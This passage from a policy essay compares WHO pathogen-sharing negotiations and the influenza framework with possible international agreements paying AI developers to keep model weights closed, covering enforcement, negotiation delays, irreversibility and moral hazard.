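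For this reason, Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that access to samples gives countries little reliable leverage over drug companies. Love would have governments enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise and buy the finished products, which doesn't require proof of where a company got its virus. Pakistan told the November meeting that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for prompt, lawful and traceable access. Both points are reasonable, but Love's method looks easier to enforce. Governments could apply this method to AI by letting a developer sell in their markets only if it had delivered the access it promised to others.

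Slow negotiation would be a serious problem. WHO's members took four years to move from their first resolution on Indonesia's complaint to the 2011 framework. If a model's release value fell by 20% each quarter, about 3% would be left after four years. An AI agreement that postponed the terms of payment, as the Pandemic Agreement did, might be obsolete before anyone could sign it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

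Indonesia withheld samples that it could hand over later, and it resumed some sharing within a year. The delay put people at risk, but each new sample made up for part of the loss. Either side in the pathogen talks can therefore walk out and return. A developer that publishes weights during a dispute can't take them back afterward, so a payer negotiating over weights may get only one chance.

Sequence data are closer to weights because both are files that anyone can copy. The federated model resembles hosted access because the supplier keeps control of the data and users must accept the supplier's terms. Many scientists dislike restrictions on sequences, and many developers dislike closed models, because both make it harder to build on other people's work.

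Cheating is easier to detect with model weights than with pathogens. Nobody can hide an open release for long, but a government can hide an outbreak, and according to Ramakrishnan the EU worries that some governments would not report a pathogen that posed no immediate risk. However, payments for withholding weights carry more moral hazard than rewards for reporting pathogens, because a company chooses whether to train a dangerous model, while a country has little control over whether a new virus appears on its territory.

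The most important difference is that the influenza framework rewards countries for sharing, while a payment for closed weights would reward a developer for sharing less. If the framework works, researchers everywhere get the virus and poorer countries get some of the vaccine. Paying for closed weights would deny the model to people who had hoped to download it. Governments that have spent years demanding a fair return for what they give away could reasonably ask what they would get for giving up free models, and the pathogen talks suggest that they would want those benefits written into a contract.
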